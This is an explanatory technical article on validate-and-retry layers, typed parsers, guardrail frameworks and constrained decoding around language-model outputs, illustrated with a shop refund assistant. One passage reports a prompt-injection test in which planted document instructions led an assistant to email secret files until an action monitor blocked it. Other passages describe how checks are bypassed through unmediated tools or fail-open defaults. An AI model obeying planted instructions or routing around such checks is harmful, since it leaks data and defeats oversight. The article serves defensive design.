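# Validate-and-retry layers and runtime shields around language-model outputs

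## What does a program rely on when it uses a language model's output?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text (the *prompt*) and returns text. Many programs now send prompts to a model and act on the string it returns, for example by filling in a database field, sending an email or paying out money. The string can be malformed, or well formed but wrong, so developers commonly put a layer of ordinary code between the model and whatever acts on its output. In this layer, a *validator* accepts or rejects each output, and a *retry loop* calls the model again after a rejection. The layer passes on only the outputs that the validator accepts. The *fallback* is what the layer does when it runs out of allowed attempts. A similar layer, the *shield*, comes from research on safe reinforcement learning, in which software learns to act by trial and error.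 A shield permits only actions from which the system can still stay safe.

Language models' replies fail format checks often enough that a program without such checks will eventually receive something its author did not plan for. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) put questions to nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026, wrote the required format into the prompt, and ran every reply through a validator. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 (28%) failed. This is not a general error rate for these models, because the count includes retries, which happen only after a failure, and the format had tight length limits.

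### A refund assistant

Suppose an online shop uses a language model as its customer-service assistant. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The model reads the conversation and proposes a call of the form `refund(order, amount, method)`, such as `refund(A17, 60, card)`. A separate program, the executor, moves the money. The shop allows at most 100 in total refunds over the life of an order, and has a queue where human staff handle cases the software cannot settle.

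*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants on very similar work, using simulated airline and retail conversations from the τ²-Bench benchmark. Its retail rules track each order's original payment method from one call to the next.

The executor's author had to take something for granted about the calls coming in. Written out, it is roughly this:

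- **Assumption (A):** every call that reaches the executor names a real order of this customer, gives a positive amount that keeps the order's total at or below 100, and names the method the customer paid with.
- **Guarantee (G):** the executor moves exactly that amount, once, and no order ever gets back more than 100.

This description doesn't specify what the executor does if it receives `refund(A17, 1000, card)` or an apology in prose. The executor might crash, or it might pay out 1,000. The author could add tests for these cases to the executor, but those tests would then be the checking layer.

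### Contracts between components

Computer scientists have studied such pairs for decades. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, trace the idea to Floyd-Hoare logic, which describes a piece of code by a condition that must hold before it runs (the *precondition*) and one that holds afterwards (the *postcondition*). In their view, contracts are useful mainly because they force designers to state assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden until someone puts the parts together.

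A precondition covers only the moment the code starts, but when several processes run at once, another process can change the data halfway through. Jones (1983), in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, therefore added a *rely-condition*, which limits the changes a process has to tolerate from the others, and a *guarantee-condition*, which limits the changes it may make itself. In one of his examples, several processes search an array for the first entry with some property and share a variable holding the lowest index found so far. Each process relies on the others never to increase that variable and guarantees the same in return. The processes can run together correctly because each one's guarantee-condition implies the rely-conditions of the others. If something breaks the rely-condition, the specification does not constrain the program's behavior.

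Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, illustrates the idea with a courier in Paris. The client hands over a package of at most 5 kilograms and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. If the package is overweight or the client hasn't paid, the courier has no obligation. Meyer drew from this a rule that programmers still argue about: a condition belongs either in the precondition or in a test inside the routine, never in both, because duplicate checks add code, which adds bugs. The caller must guarantee the precondition but doesn't have to test it before every call if the preceding step already ensures it.

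The version that suits the refund executor best comes from work on embedded systems. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, define a *run* as a complete history of everything a system's variables and connections do, and treat any requirement as the set of runs that meet it. An *assume-guarantee contract* is then a pair (A, G) of such sets. A component whose possible runs form the set M satisfies the contract when

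M ∩ A ⊆ G,

that is, when every run of the component that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee. Runs outside A count for nothing. An executor that pays out 1,000 on a bad call satisfies its contract perfectly well, and the shop has still lost the money. So the whole weight falls on whoever is supposed to make A true.

Contract theory gives some reason to doubt that the language model can be that party. Meyer classed a broken postcondition as a bug in the component that should have delivered it, and somebody then fixes the bug. Verma describes a format check on a model's reply as a contract in Meyer's sense, but points out that the developer cannot correct the model and can only call it again. Eiffel Software's tutorial for Meyer's programming language limits contracts to relations between two software modules and calls for ordinary tests on input from a person or an external device.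 On that view, a program should treat a model's reply like text a customer types into a web form, and the contract should begin only after the reply passes the check, which seems right for refunds.

### Any string may come back

Computer scientists have a standard way to reason about a component without knowing what it will do. In *Guarded Commands, Nondeterminacy and Formal Derivation of Programs* (1975), Dijkstra showed how to prove properties of programs whose starting state does not determine their final state. Later authors distinguished the choices by who makes them. In *Refinement Calculus*, Back and von Wright (1997) treated a program as a contract between independent agents and as a game between two players. Conventionally, the "angel" makes the choices under the program's control and the "demon" makes the rest. *Demonic nondeterminism* means that a claim about the program must hold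 whatever the demon chooses.

Mamouras (2016), in *Synthesis of Strategies Using the Hoare Logic of Angelic and Demonic Nondeterminism*, gives user input as a typical case of demonic nondeterminism, since a programmer can usually assume nothing about it. He also uses demonic nondeterminism to represent an observer's ignorance. Suppose an observer knows only that a number is negative and the program adds one. The observer must allow for a result that is negative or zero, although the computer's arithmetic is definite. This second use matters here because a model may well return the same reply to the same prompt every time, but the developer still doesn't know in advance what that reply is.

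For the shop, the method replaces the call to the model with the instruction "choose any string". The argument uses no facts about the model's training, prompt or test scores. Palumbo and colleagues take this position in their system, treating the model as an untrusted component that may attempt any action.

Demonic reasoning treats a model that goes wrong once in a million replies the same as one that always goes wrong. It produces no failure rates, so a shop that wants to know how many refunds will end up with its staff also needs probabilities. But conclusions reached this way still hold if the shop changes the model or rewrites the prompt, or if a customer tries to manipulate the assistant.

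Under this reading, the bare model cannot make A true. If the model may return any string and that string goes straight to the executor, making A true requires R ⊆ A, where R is the set of all runs. The reply `refund(A17, 1000, card)` produces a run outside A, so the condition fails. A better prompt may make that reply rare, but the reply is still possible.

Now put a checking layer between the two. It accepts any string whatever, so its own assumption is R. Its guarantee, L, is that the executor receives only calls that passed the check. Benveniste and colleagues give a formula for two components working together:

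assumption = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), guarantee = G₁ ∩ G₂.

The ¬ sign means "all runs outside". (The formula expects each guarantee in the form "G, or else the assumption failed", which does not change which components satisfy the contract.) The surroundings must meet both assumptions, except where the components' own guarantees already ensure them. With A₁ = R for the layer and A₂ = A for the executor, the combined assumption contains A together with every run outside L. If the check is at least as strict as A, so that L ⊆ A, those two sets make up R, and the layer and executor together require no assumption about the model. The check ensures that whatever reaches the executor satisfies A, so A no longer depends on the model's behavior. This is Meyer's case in which an earlier step already ensures the condition.

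The validator has to look up orders, payment methods and past refunds, so the pair depends on the shop's ledger being right rather than on the model being right. It also depends on the ledger not changing between the check and the payment. Meyer warned that when programs run in parallel, a fact can change after it is tested and before the call that depends on it. Suppose the model proposes two refunds of 60 on order A17 within a second. Both checks pass because the ledger shows nothing refunded yet, and 120 goes out. The layer needs a rely-condition of the kind Jones described, that nothing else may raise the order's refund total between the check and the payment. In practice the shop would lock the order's record until the money has moved.

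### Safety, liveness and the errors of a validator

"No order ever gets back more than 100" is a *safety property*, a requirement that something bad never happens. If the shop breaks it, a finite part of the ledger, ending at the payment that took an order over the limit, is enough to show the breach. "Every refund request eventually gets a payment, a refusal or a member of staff" is a *liveness property*, a requirement that something good eventually happens. No finite record can show that the shop has broken it, because a customer who has waited three weeks may still get an answer tomorrow.

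The distinction matters because a layer that rejects everything never breaks the cap. Mamouras's logic has a similar gap, since it applies only to the final state of runs that end, and the angel wins automatically if the program never stops. A retry loop without a limit could therefore meet the shop's safety requirement forever while the customer with the broken lamp never gets a reply.

Everything above assumed a check at least as strict as A, but real validators are less strict in places. A *false accept* is an output that passes the check although it breaks the requirement. Suppose the shop's validator checks the form of the call, the cap and the payment method, but not whether A17 belongs to the customer in the conversation. A refund on another customer's order would pass, and A would be false again. Code can't check some requirements at all. Deciding whether the lamp really arrived broken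 takes judgement, and a second model asked to judge it can also be wrong.

A *false reject* is the opposite error, in which the validator refuses an output that meets the requirement. Verma collected 681 failed replies that the model had wrapped in a code fence, the row of backticks that marks a block of code in chat windows. Once the fences were removed, 48.0% passed. If the shop cares only about the refund call inside the fence, those rejections were false. The other replies had another fault, mostly text over the length limit, which the original error message did not mention.

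Another of Verma's cases is harder to classify. A model was asked for an identifier for something named after a street address. It returned `888_7th_avenue`, which matches the name, but the validator rejected it because identifiers had to begin with a letter. Whether this was a false reject depends on whether the requirement is the written pattern or the purpose its author had in mind. Developers can count false accepts and false rejects only if they have stated the requirement somewhere outside the validator's code.

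Sometimes a check returns no result, for instance because the ledger does not respond. A *fail-closed* layer then blocks the refund and sends it to the staff queue, while a *fail-open* layer lets it through. The shop should fail closed for payments, but it might reasonably fail open when checking whether a reply is polite.

A policy writer can also make this choice without noticing. Palumbo and colleagues write their policies in Datalog, a rule language in which any fact the system cannot derive counts as false. Deny rules override allow rules, and if no rule fires, the operator's default applies. If the default is allow and the ledger entry is missing, the rule "deny if the ledger shows 100 already refunded" does not fire and the refund goes through. The rule "allow only if the ledger shows enough room under the cap", with a default of deny, blocks the same refund.

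### Where a layer can act

A layer can step in at four points between the customer's message and the movement of money.

| Point | What the layer does in the shop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call | Writes the cap into the prompt, filters the customer's text | The model may still return anything |
| During generation | Removes every next token that would break the form of a refund call | Facts outside the text, such as earlier refunds |
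| After generation | Parses the finished reply, compares it with the ledger, retries on failure | Changes between the check and the payment |
| Before the tool call takes effect | Holds the call, reads the current state, releases or blocks it | Payments that take another route |

Measures taken before the call can make bad proposals rarer, but they cannot establish A. Palumbo and colleagues gave an assistant built on GPT-4.1-mini a document to summarize and email, and planted instructions in the document to send top-secret files to an outside address. When the only protection was a warning in the prompt, the assistant sent the files in all five trials. When a monitor checked each action before it took effect, the assistant sent them in none, and it still completed the harmless version of the task every time. Five trials with one small model provide little evidence about rates, but a single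 failure is enough to disprove a claim about every possible output.

*Constrained decoding*, which controls the output during generation, can ensure that the call has the right form, but it has trouble with conditions that relate one part of an output to another. Verma notes that JSON Schema, a common language for describing formats, has no equivalent for these cross-field checks. Verma therefore keeps a validator after the model even where decoding is constrained.

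In a program that asks for one proposal and executes it at once, the last two points are nearly the same. They differ when the model works as an *agent*, making a series of tool calls and reading each result before the next. A call that would be harmless on its own may then be wrong because of what came before it, as with the second refund of 60, so the check must cover the history as well as the text. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee requires that the facts given to the policy be accurate and that every relevant action pass through the monitor before it has any outside effect. The second requirement is known as *complete mediation*. If the assistant also has a general web tool that can reach the payment provider directly, refunds made through that tool bypass the check on `refund`, and the cap of 100 no longer holds.

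## What do validators, typed parsers and guardrail frameworks do?

Few developers write the layer between a model and an executor from scratch. Many use a *typed parser*, a library that turns the model's text into a value of a declared type or reports why it can't. Others use a *guardrail framework*, a toolkit that runs configurable checks on inputs, outputs and tool calls and acts on the results. Pydantic is the usual parser in Python, and Instructor and Pydantic AI, both described below, rely on it.

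### From a string to a refund

Suppose the shop's developer has declared a type called `Refund` with three fields. The `order` is text, the `amount` is a whole number from 1 to 100, and the `method` is either `card` or `credit`, meaning store credit. The model replies with this:

`{"order": "A17", "amount": "60", "method": "card"}`

The quotation marks around 60 make it text rather than a number. A typed parser works through the reply in this order:

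1. It receives a string of characters, which could just as well be an apology.
2. It parses the string as JSON, a text format for structured data. If a bracket is missing, it stops with an error. Otherwise it has a set of named values, in which `amount` is still the text "60".
3. It compares each value with the declared type and converts it if its rules permit, so the text "60" becomes the number 60. Programmers call this *type coercion*.
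4. It applies the constraints on single fields, here that the amount lies between 1 and 100.
5. It runs the checks that involve several fields. If the shop never sends less than 5 to a card, an amount of 3 and the method `card` are each fine alone but fail together.
6. It builds a `Refund` object holding the number 60. This is the typed value, and the executor should accept nothing else.

If an early step fails, the errors that later steps would catch go unreported. Pydantic can report several invalid fields at once, such as a negative price and a too-short name in an example from Instructor's *Retry Mechanisms*. But if the reply isn't JSON, the error report won't cover field values such as the amount. Verma's replies in code fences had this problem.

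Parsers differ most in when they convert values from one type to another. By default, Pydantic uses *lax mode*, which converts a value if there is a clear rule for doing so. In *strict mode*, it rejects the text "60" where the type requires a number. Pydantic AI, the same company's framework for building agents, is strict by design in one case. A developer can turn an external JSON schema into an output type called `StructuredDict`. According to Pydantic's *Output*, the text "42" in an integer field then causes an error if validation is switched on, although an ordinary Pydantic class would convert it.

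Lax mode avoids false rejects over punctuation, but it can lose information. If the developer had declared order numbers as integers, a lax parser might turn order 0017 into 17, which could be someone else's order. The conversion seems harmless for a refund amount, since the cap applies to the converted number.

Some parsers also repair text that isn't valid JSON. *Source code for ffai.core.structured_output* (Quinonez, 2025) passes each reply to `json_repair`, a library that fixes faults such as missing brackets, and then to Pydantic. A reply still fails if it contains no JSON, or if it contains a list where the type calls for a single object.

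Repairing a reply can avoid a retry, but the repaired text may not be what the model was writing. Suppose a length limit cuts the reply off at `"amount": 10`, one digit short of 100. A standard parser rejects the fragment because the closing bracket is missing. A repairing parser may add the bracket and return a refund of 10, which passes every check. Instructor's *Error Handling* lists a separate error for replies that hit the length limit, and a program that repairs text should check for that error first. Parsers that search prose for JSON run a similar risk, because a sentence like "I can't approve this, but the call would have been…" may end with a valid refund. In both cases the checks run afterward and still enforce the cap, but the shop may pay the wrong amount or pay a refund that the model declined.

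By now the original text and the parsed value can differ, so the executor has to use the parsed value. For example, a JSON object can contain the same name twice, and parsers differ in which entry they keep. Given `{"amount": 1000, "amount": 60}`, Python's standard parser keeps the last entry, and 60 passes the check. If the executor then reads the original string with a parser that keeps the first entry, it pays 1,000.

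Validators can also change values. In one of Pydantic's examples, the model returns 5, a validator adds 10, and the program receives 15. A validator in Instructor's *Validation and Reasking* checks that a name contains a space and then returns the name in lowercase. Pydantic normally runs validators like these after checking the field's constraints, so the changed value can violate them. If the shop added a return-shipping fee of 10 this way, an amount of 95 would pass the limit of 100, and the parser would then return 105.

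### What acceptance establishes

An accepted output has passed whatever checks somebody wrote, and these establish very different things.

A *schema* describes the shape of the data: which fields exist, their types and the patterns they must match. Output that passes a schema check has the right shape but can still be wrong. For example, `Z99` may match the pattern for an order number even though no such order exists. Sometimes output is accepted without being checked against the schema at all. Pydantic AI sends the schema of a `StructuredDict` to the model but by default doesn't compare the reply with it. The developer has to add `validate=True`, and even then the library ignores string formats, so a field declared as an email address can hold any text.

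Ordinary code can check any rule that a program can compute from the output, such as the one about small card refunds, but the check has to be attached to the type in use. Instructor's documentation introduces a class with a validator that requires names to be in capitals. The next code block, which calls the model, declares the class again without the validator, so it prints a lowercase "jason" and raises no error.

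Other requirements, such as who placed order A17, depend on facts outside the reply, which the validator must look up in records the shop trusts. In an example from Pydantic, a validator sends a query the model wrote to the database with the command `EXPLAIN`, which makes the database plan the query without running it. If this succeeds, the database can run the query, but the query may still answer a different question from the one the user asked.

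Pydantic and Instructor also show how to check a quotation. The model must copy out the words that support its claim, and the validator searches for them in the source. This catches invented quotations, but not real ones that fail to support the claim.

Lookups can fail in a new way, because the program has to pass the trusted records to the validator. The quotation check in Instructor's *Retry Logic with Tenacity* searches the source text only if the program supplied it. If the developer forgets to supply it, the check fails open and accepts every quotation. A similar snippet in Pydantic's *Agent libraries* checks a country against a list. It treats a missing list as empty, so it fails closed and rejects every country. This difference comes from a few characters of code.

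A developer can avoid some lookups by leaving the model less to fill in. Pydantic AI's `Choices` function builds the set of permitted answers at run time, so the shop could offer only this customer's orders and let the model pick one. A tool can also submit a record straight from the database, so the model doesn't have to copy long identifiers. The payment method could probably be dropped from the refund call, since the ledger already holds it.

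Finally, some requirements need judgement, so developers use a model to check them. Instructor's `llm_validator` takes a rule in plain English, such as "don't say objectionable things", and the judging model also writes the error message. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from the chip maker NVIDIA, has a similar check, or *rail*, called `self check output`. According to NVIDIA, it sends the answer to a model and blocks it if the verdict is negative. In both cases, an answer passes if the judging model approves it, but that model can also return anything, including a wrong verdict.

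So the judge's verdict needs parsing as well. NVIDIA warns that an empty or truncated verdict may count as unsafe, which blocks a good answer. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 0.24 corrected the opposite error, in which content-safety checks counted unparseable verdicts as successes.

A guardrail can fail even when its model judges a message correctly, because the code that acts on the judgment may be wrong. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, the Agents SDK, includes an example meant to stop a customer-service assistant from doing math homework. A model reports whether the message is homework, but the next line triggers the block when the answer is *no*, so the code lets homework through and blocks everything else. The same example in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* has the correct comparison. A test with one permitted and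 one forbidden message would have caught the mistake.

### Asking again

DSPy is a framework for building programs out of calls to language models. *DSPy Assertions* (2023) let users state requirements as true-or-false conditions. When an output failed one, the program tried again with the failed output and the error message in the prompt. Most current libraries do something similar, but they differ in what triggers a retry.

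Instructor retries when the reply isn't valid JSON or when Pydantic rejects it. Pydantic AI does too, and Pydantic's *Retries* lists several more triggers: a tool that takes too long, a call to a tool that doesn't exist, a response with nothing usable in it, and `ModelRetry`, an error that the developer's code can raise. Spring AI, a Java framework, calls the model again when a reply doesn't match the schema, but only if `validateSchema()` is turned on, as Spring AI's *Schema Validation & Self-Correction* explains. In Guardrails AI, another Python toolkit, the developer chooses an action for each validator, and only some of these actions call the model again.

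Implementations differ in what they send the model on a retry. Instructor adds the rejected reply to the conversation, followed by "Please correct the function call; errors encountered" and the list of errors. Pydantic AI also keeps the rejected call in the history and ends its error list with "Fix the errors and try again." Spring AI appends the validation error to the user's prompt. Quinonez's code does the same and leaves out the rejected reply, so the model receives an error that an amount was too high, but not the call that contained the amount.

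The error message can also carry information that the model shouldn't have. "Order A18 belongs to another customer" confirms that A18 exists, and the assistant may repeat this in the chat. Pydantic guards against a related leak when a tool submits a record as the final output and the record fails validation. The error message lists the failed fields and the reasons but omits the values, which could include data the tool had not otherwise given the model. The shop could likewise say only that the order number is not valid for this conversation.

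#### Counting attempts

The *retry budget* is the maximum number of attempts before the fallback takes over, but library settings usually count only the retries after the first attempt. In Instructor, `max_retries=2` permits three attempts, and the option table in its retry guide lists a default of 0. Pydantic AI's default is one retry (two attempts), and Quinonez's is two retries (three attempts). Spring AI's documentation gives the default as "up to 3 attempts" in one place and "3 retry attempts" in another, which could mean three calls or four.

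Instructor retries network errors separately from invalid output. In one Instructor example, the model provider first refuses a request because of a rate limit, then returns invalid JSON, then reports a server error, and finally returns a good reply. Instructor counts these four network requests as two attempts. Guardrails AI handles both kinds of failure together. According to its *Error and Remediation*, it automatically repeats a call after connection errors, rate limits and replies with the wrong structure, waiting longer each time, up to 60 seconds between requests.

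A run can be long even when the retry limit is low. Pydantic AI counts failures separately for each tool and resets the count when the tool succeeds, so a tool that alternates between failure and success can fail many times with a limit of one retry. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the invented name gets its own count, so a model that invents a different name each time gets a new count each time. Developers who want a firm limit on the whole run can set one with Pydantic AI's usage limits.

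Instructor can also stop retrying once the attempts have used a given number of tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure text. It checks the total only after a reply has failed, so the last call can exceed the limit, and Instructor accepts a valid reply even if it exceeds the limit. Instructor checks the time limit between attempts and doesn't interrupt a call in progress.

NeMo Guardrails and the Agents SDK mostly don't retry after a failed check. A NeMo rail that blocks an answer returns a refusal. In the Agents SDK, a failed check on the final output raises an error that halts the run. A check attached to a tool can instead skip the call and give the model a message such as "Remove secrets before calling this tool." The model may then try another call, which amounts to a retry without a retry count.

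DSPy has since moved to scoring outputs. Its *Output Refinement* describes two modules, `BestOfN` and `Refine`. For both, the developer supplies a scoring function, a threshold and a maximum number of attempts, N. `BestOfN` makes several attempts and returns the best result. `Refine` also generates feedback after each unsuccessful attempt except the last.

### Checks that come too late

Chat programs usually *stream* a reply, showing each piece as the model produces it. A validator that needs the complete reply can't check it before users see part of it. Spring AI therefore doesn't support streaming while `validateSchema()` is on. Instructor doesn't allow it when a token budget is set. In Guardrails AI, only two of the seven actions work with streaming, one that raises an error and one that only writes to the log.

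NeMo Guardrails checks a stream in chunks of 200 tokens and includes the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, so that a sentence spanning two chunks isn't checked in halves. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* explains that, by default, the user receives each chunk before the rail checks it. If the rail then blocks a chunk, the stream ends with an error message, but the user already has the text. Developers can set `stream_first` to false so that the rail checks each chunk first, but this delays every chunk. The default might be tolerable in a chat window when the blocked text is only a slightly rude sentence, but it doesn't protect a program that acts on text as it arrives.

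When output is streamed, Pydantic AI runs validators on each partial output and once more on the complete one. A flag marks whether the output is partial, and Pydantic's example uses it to skip the length check until a story is finished. Readers therefore see the opening lines of a story that may turn out too short. *Output functions*, which receive the model's final answer as their arguments, are also called on both partial and complete outputs. If the shop made its refund executor an output function and streamed the run, the library would call it several times for one refund. Pydantic tells developers to test the flag before any action with outside effects, so the shop's guarantee that money moves only once would depend on a developer remembering to add that test.

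Rejecting an answer doesn't necessarily stop the tool calls that came with it. A model can return a final answer and request ordinary tools in the same response. If Pydantic AI rejects the answer, it still runs those tools and then sends the model both the errors and the results. For example, if a model requested a refund alongside a badly formatted summary, the refund would be issued even though the summary was rejected. Any check on the refund therefore has to be attached to the refund tool.

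Timing also matters for checks on the customer's message. By default, the Agents SDK runs these checks alongside the model to save time. OpenAI warns that the model may already have run tools by the time a check fails. Setting `runInParallel` to false makes the model wait until the checks finish.

Some outputs are never checked. In the Agents SDK, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks only for the agent that writes the final answer. Tool checks cover functions the developer has defined, but not hosted tools or built-in ones such as the shell. In NeMo Guardrails, the model's reasoning text bypasses the output rails, according to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*, and the function for checking messages without generating a reply doesn't run tool rails. OpenAI advises putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect, which would bring an SDK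 user close to complete mediation.

A developer can also require a person's approval for a tool call. The run then stops, and the program can save the run's state and resume it when the decision arrives. The ledger may change while a refund waits for approval, so the ledger check has to run after the approval, even if it already ran before.

### When attempts run out or the check crashes

Guardrails AI has the most explicit list of actions for handling a rejected output. Its *OnFail Actions* shows what all seven do with the same rude reply, "damn you!". The action `fix` returns "you!", `filter` and `refrain` return nothing, and `noop` returns "damn you!" and adds a note to the log. This table shows the results for a refund, where the model has proposed `refund(A17, 1000, card)` and a validator has rejected the amount.

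| Action | What the executor receives | Does an unchecked value get out? |
|---|---|---|
| `exception` | Nothing; the program gets an error | No |
| `refrain` | An empty value, `None` | No |
| `filter` | The order and the method, without the amount | **Yes**: the remaining fields passed, but nobody checked the shortened call |
| `fix` | A replacement that the validator's author supplied, perhaps 100 | **Yes**, unless the program checks the replacement |
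| `fix_reask` | The replacement if it passes a second check, otherwise a new proposal | No, as long as a check passes |
| `reask` | A new proposal that passes | No, as long as a check passes |
| `noop` | The refund of 1,000, with a log entry | **Yes** |

The `filter` action is risky because an executor written by someone else might treat a missing amount as "refund everything". The `fix` action changes the payment to 100, which meets the cap but is not the amount the model generated or the customer requested. The program may not detect the change. In one example, Guardrails AI replaces a name and an email address with placeholders and then reports that validation passed. That result applies to the altered text, so a developer who wants to know how often the model's original output fails has to check the log.

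For `reask`, the developer sets the number of attempts with `num_reasks`. Guardrails AI's guides to these actions don't cover what the program receives when the attempts run out, so a developer should test that case before connecting an executor. For more complex programs, Guardrails AI recommends `exception` over `reask` and `fix`, because the program can then handle different errors differently.

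The other libraries offer actions from much the same set. A validator crash is separate from a rejection, and the documentation covers crashes less well.

| Library | After the last rejection | When the check crashes | Can an unchecked value get out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor | Raises an error with the failed replies attached | A `ValueError` inside a validator counts as a rejection | Only if the program uses the attached replies |
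| Pydantic AI | Raises `UnexpectedModelBehavior` | The run ends with the error, unless the developer has added a handler | **Yes** while streaming, if the validator skips partial outputs |
| Quinonez's code | Returns `parsed=None` with the last raw reply attached | Errors other than Pydantic's stop the program | Only if the program uses the raw reply |
| Spring AI | Not documented | Not documented | Unclear |
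| Guardrails AI | Not documented for `reask`; other actions as above | Not documented | **Yes** with `noop`, `filter` or `fix` |
| NeMo Guardrails (NVIDIA) | Returns a set refusal, at the first rejection | Streaming output rails block, since version 0.24 | **Yes** while streaming, by default |
| DSPy | Returns the best attempt | An error in the module uses up one attempt | **Yes**, if no attempt reached the threshold |
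| Agents SDK (OpenAI) | Raises an error, at the first rejection of a final output | Depends on the check; the companion library continues by default | **Yes**, with the companion library's default |

DSPy's entry reflects the fact that `BestOfN` returns the best result it finds. In DSPy's own example, the scoring function gives 1 to a one-word answer and 0 to anything else, and the program makes up to three attempts. If all three answers have two words, they all score 0, and the program still returns one that breaks the rule. A program that uses `BestOfN` for refunds would have to score the returned call again before paying. DSPy's older assertions made the choice between stopping and continuing more visible. As DSPy described them, `Assert` raised an error after the last retry, while `Suggest` logged the failure and carried on.

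Instructor treats `ValueError` this way because Pydantic validators raise that error to reject a value. If the ledger returns a damaged record and the validator raises a `ValueError` while reading it, Instructor reports the error to the model as though the refund were wrong. The model can't repair the ledger, so retrying doesn't help, though no money moves. A developer can avoid this by catching ledger errors inside the validator and raising a different type of exception.

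By contrast, if a check can't run in OpenAI's companion library for the Agents SDK, for example because somebody misspelled the name of the judging model, the library by default reports that the check found nothing, and the program continues. OpenAI's *Quickstart* calls this "fail-safe mode", but the usual term is fail-open. A team that kept the default could run for weeks with a misspelled model name and no working check. Setting `raise_guardrail_errors=True` makes the library raise an error instead. For security work, OpenAI tells developers to fail closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable.

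When a NeMo rail blocks an answer, the caller receives a preset refusal in plain text, which works in a chat window but not where the program requires a `Refund` object. Developers can enable exceptions, but NVIDIA's *Exceptions and Error Handling* shows that these arrive as messages with the role `exception`. They don't interrupt the program as a Python exception does, so the caller has to check the role of every response.

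Developers can also undo a library's cautious default in their own code. Instructor's page on errors gives an example, headed "Graceful Degradation", in which the program first asks for a non-negative whole number. If validation fails, it asks again with a looser type that accepts any text as the value, and if the retries run out it returns `None`. The looser reply has passed a check, but not the one the next component relies on. In the refund assistant, `amount` could then be "about sixty" or "-1000", and the executor's contract would again not cover what it did with that value.

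## How does checking afterwards compare with constraining the model as it writes?

The libraries described so far mostly check text that the model has already written. Constrained decoding removes forbidden options as the model writes. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities.

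### Masking tokens

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe the general procedure. For a refund with a cap of 100, it works like this:

1. A library translates the schema into an *automaton*, a set of states with rules for moving between them as text arrives. Simple patterns need only a finite number of states. Nested formats such as JSON also need a stack, which records the brackets that are still open.
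2. The library runs the automaton over the text so far. After `"amount": 10`, the number can end or take one more zero.
3. The library works out which tokens still leave a valid ending possible, here `0` and the comma before the next field. It sets the probability of every other token to zero. This is the *mask*.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the model gave `0` a probability of 0.3 and the comma 0.1, these become 0.75 and 0.25.
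5. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and goes back to step 2. The mask permits the token that ends the reply only once the JSON is complete.

Masking can slow generation down or speed it up. On function-call schemas, Geng and colleagues measured a median of 15.4 milliseconds per token without constraints, 30.3 with the Outlines library and 6.4 with Guidance, which fills in some tokens without a separate model step for each.

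### The same rule, different outputs

Suppose the shop's format allows only a refund of at most 100 or a handover to staff. A customer demands 1,000. The model starts a refund with probability 0.9 and a handover with probability 0.1. After starting a refund, it writes an amount within the cap only 1% of the time, while a handover is always valid.

If the program resamples until a reply passes, each attempt gives a valid refund with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and a valid handover with probability 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Each attempt passes with probability 0.109, so the program needs about 9.2 attempts on average. About 8% of the replies that pass (0.009 / 0.109) are refunds.

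With masking, both openings are allowed, so the model starts a refund 90% of the time. The mask then lets it write 100 but blocks the next zero, so the shop pays 100 after a single attempt. The model and the rule are the same in both cases, yet with resampling 92% of these customers are sent to staff, while with masking the shop pays 90% of them. Both methods send the executor only valid calls, so both satisfy the contract despite this difference.

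*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact relation. Let h be the probability that the reply, continued from here without a mask, ends up valid, and let h(v) be the same probability after adding token v. Then

P(v, given a valid ending) = P(v) × h(v) / h.

For the refund, this is 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.109, which is the 8% above. Masking replaces h(v) with 1 whenever a valid ending exists, however unlikely. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes how the algorithm commits to an opening even when the most probable endings for that opening are errors.

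According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), resampling follows the model's distribution over valid outputs, but there is no guarantee of how many attempts it needs. With a budget of three attempts, the example above would reach the fallback 71% of the time. This calculation assumes that every attempt uses the same prompt and a fresh random draw. Retrying with an error message changes the prompt, and therefore the probabilities.

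### Correcting the probabilities

The choice of method can affect how many answers are correct. In *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, turn 1,034 questions into database queries. With plain resampling, 57.6% of the queries returned the correct result, at an average of 2.06 samples per question, compared with 52.5% with masking, which took one sample per question.

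The paper's method, CARS, reached 57.8% with 1.11 samples. It lets the model write without a mask, but records every forbidden continuation it encounters and subtracts their probability from later draws, so it never repeats one. The accepted outputs still follow the model's distribution exactly. In a test that required XML files of a particular form, CARS produced 100 valid files in 440 attempts, while plain resampling couldn't do so in 2,000. CARS works less well when each failure rules out very little. When the Qwen models generated test scripts for a database, none of the exact methods produced 100 valid samples within the budget.

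Another approach is to estimate h(v). In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model to estimate it from the parser's state, using 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar. Their system, SHIM, multiplies the probability of each permitted token by the estimate. On 14 grammars for logical formulas, the simpler of its two full versions came closer to the exact distribution than masking did on 12. It took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp, an earlier method that corrects itself through repeated sampling. Masking was still best on one of four database queries.

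*GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask and changes the model instead, training it on rewards for complete outputs that it wrote under the mask.

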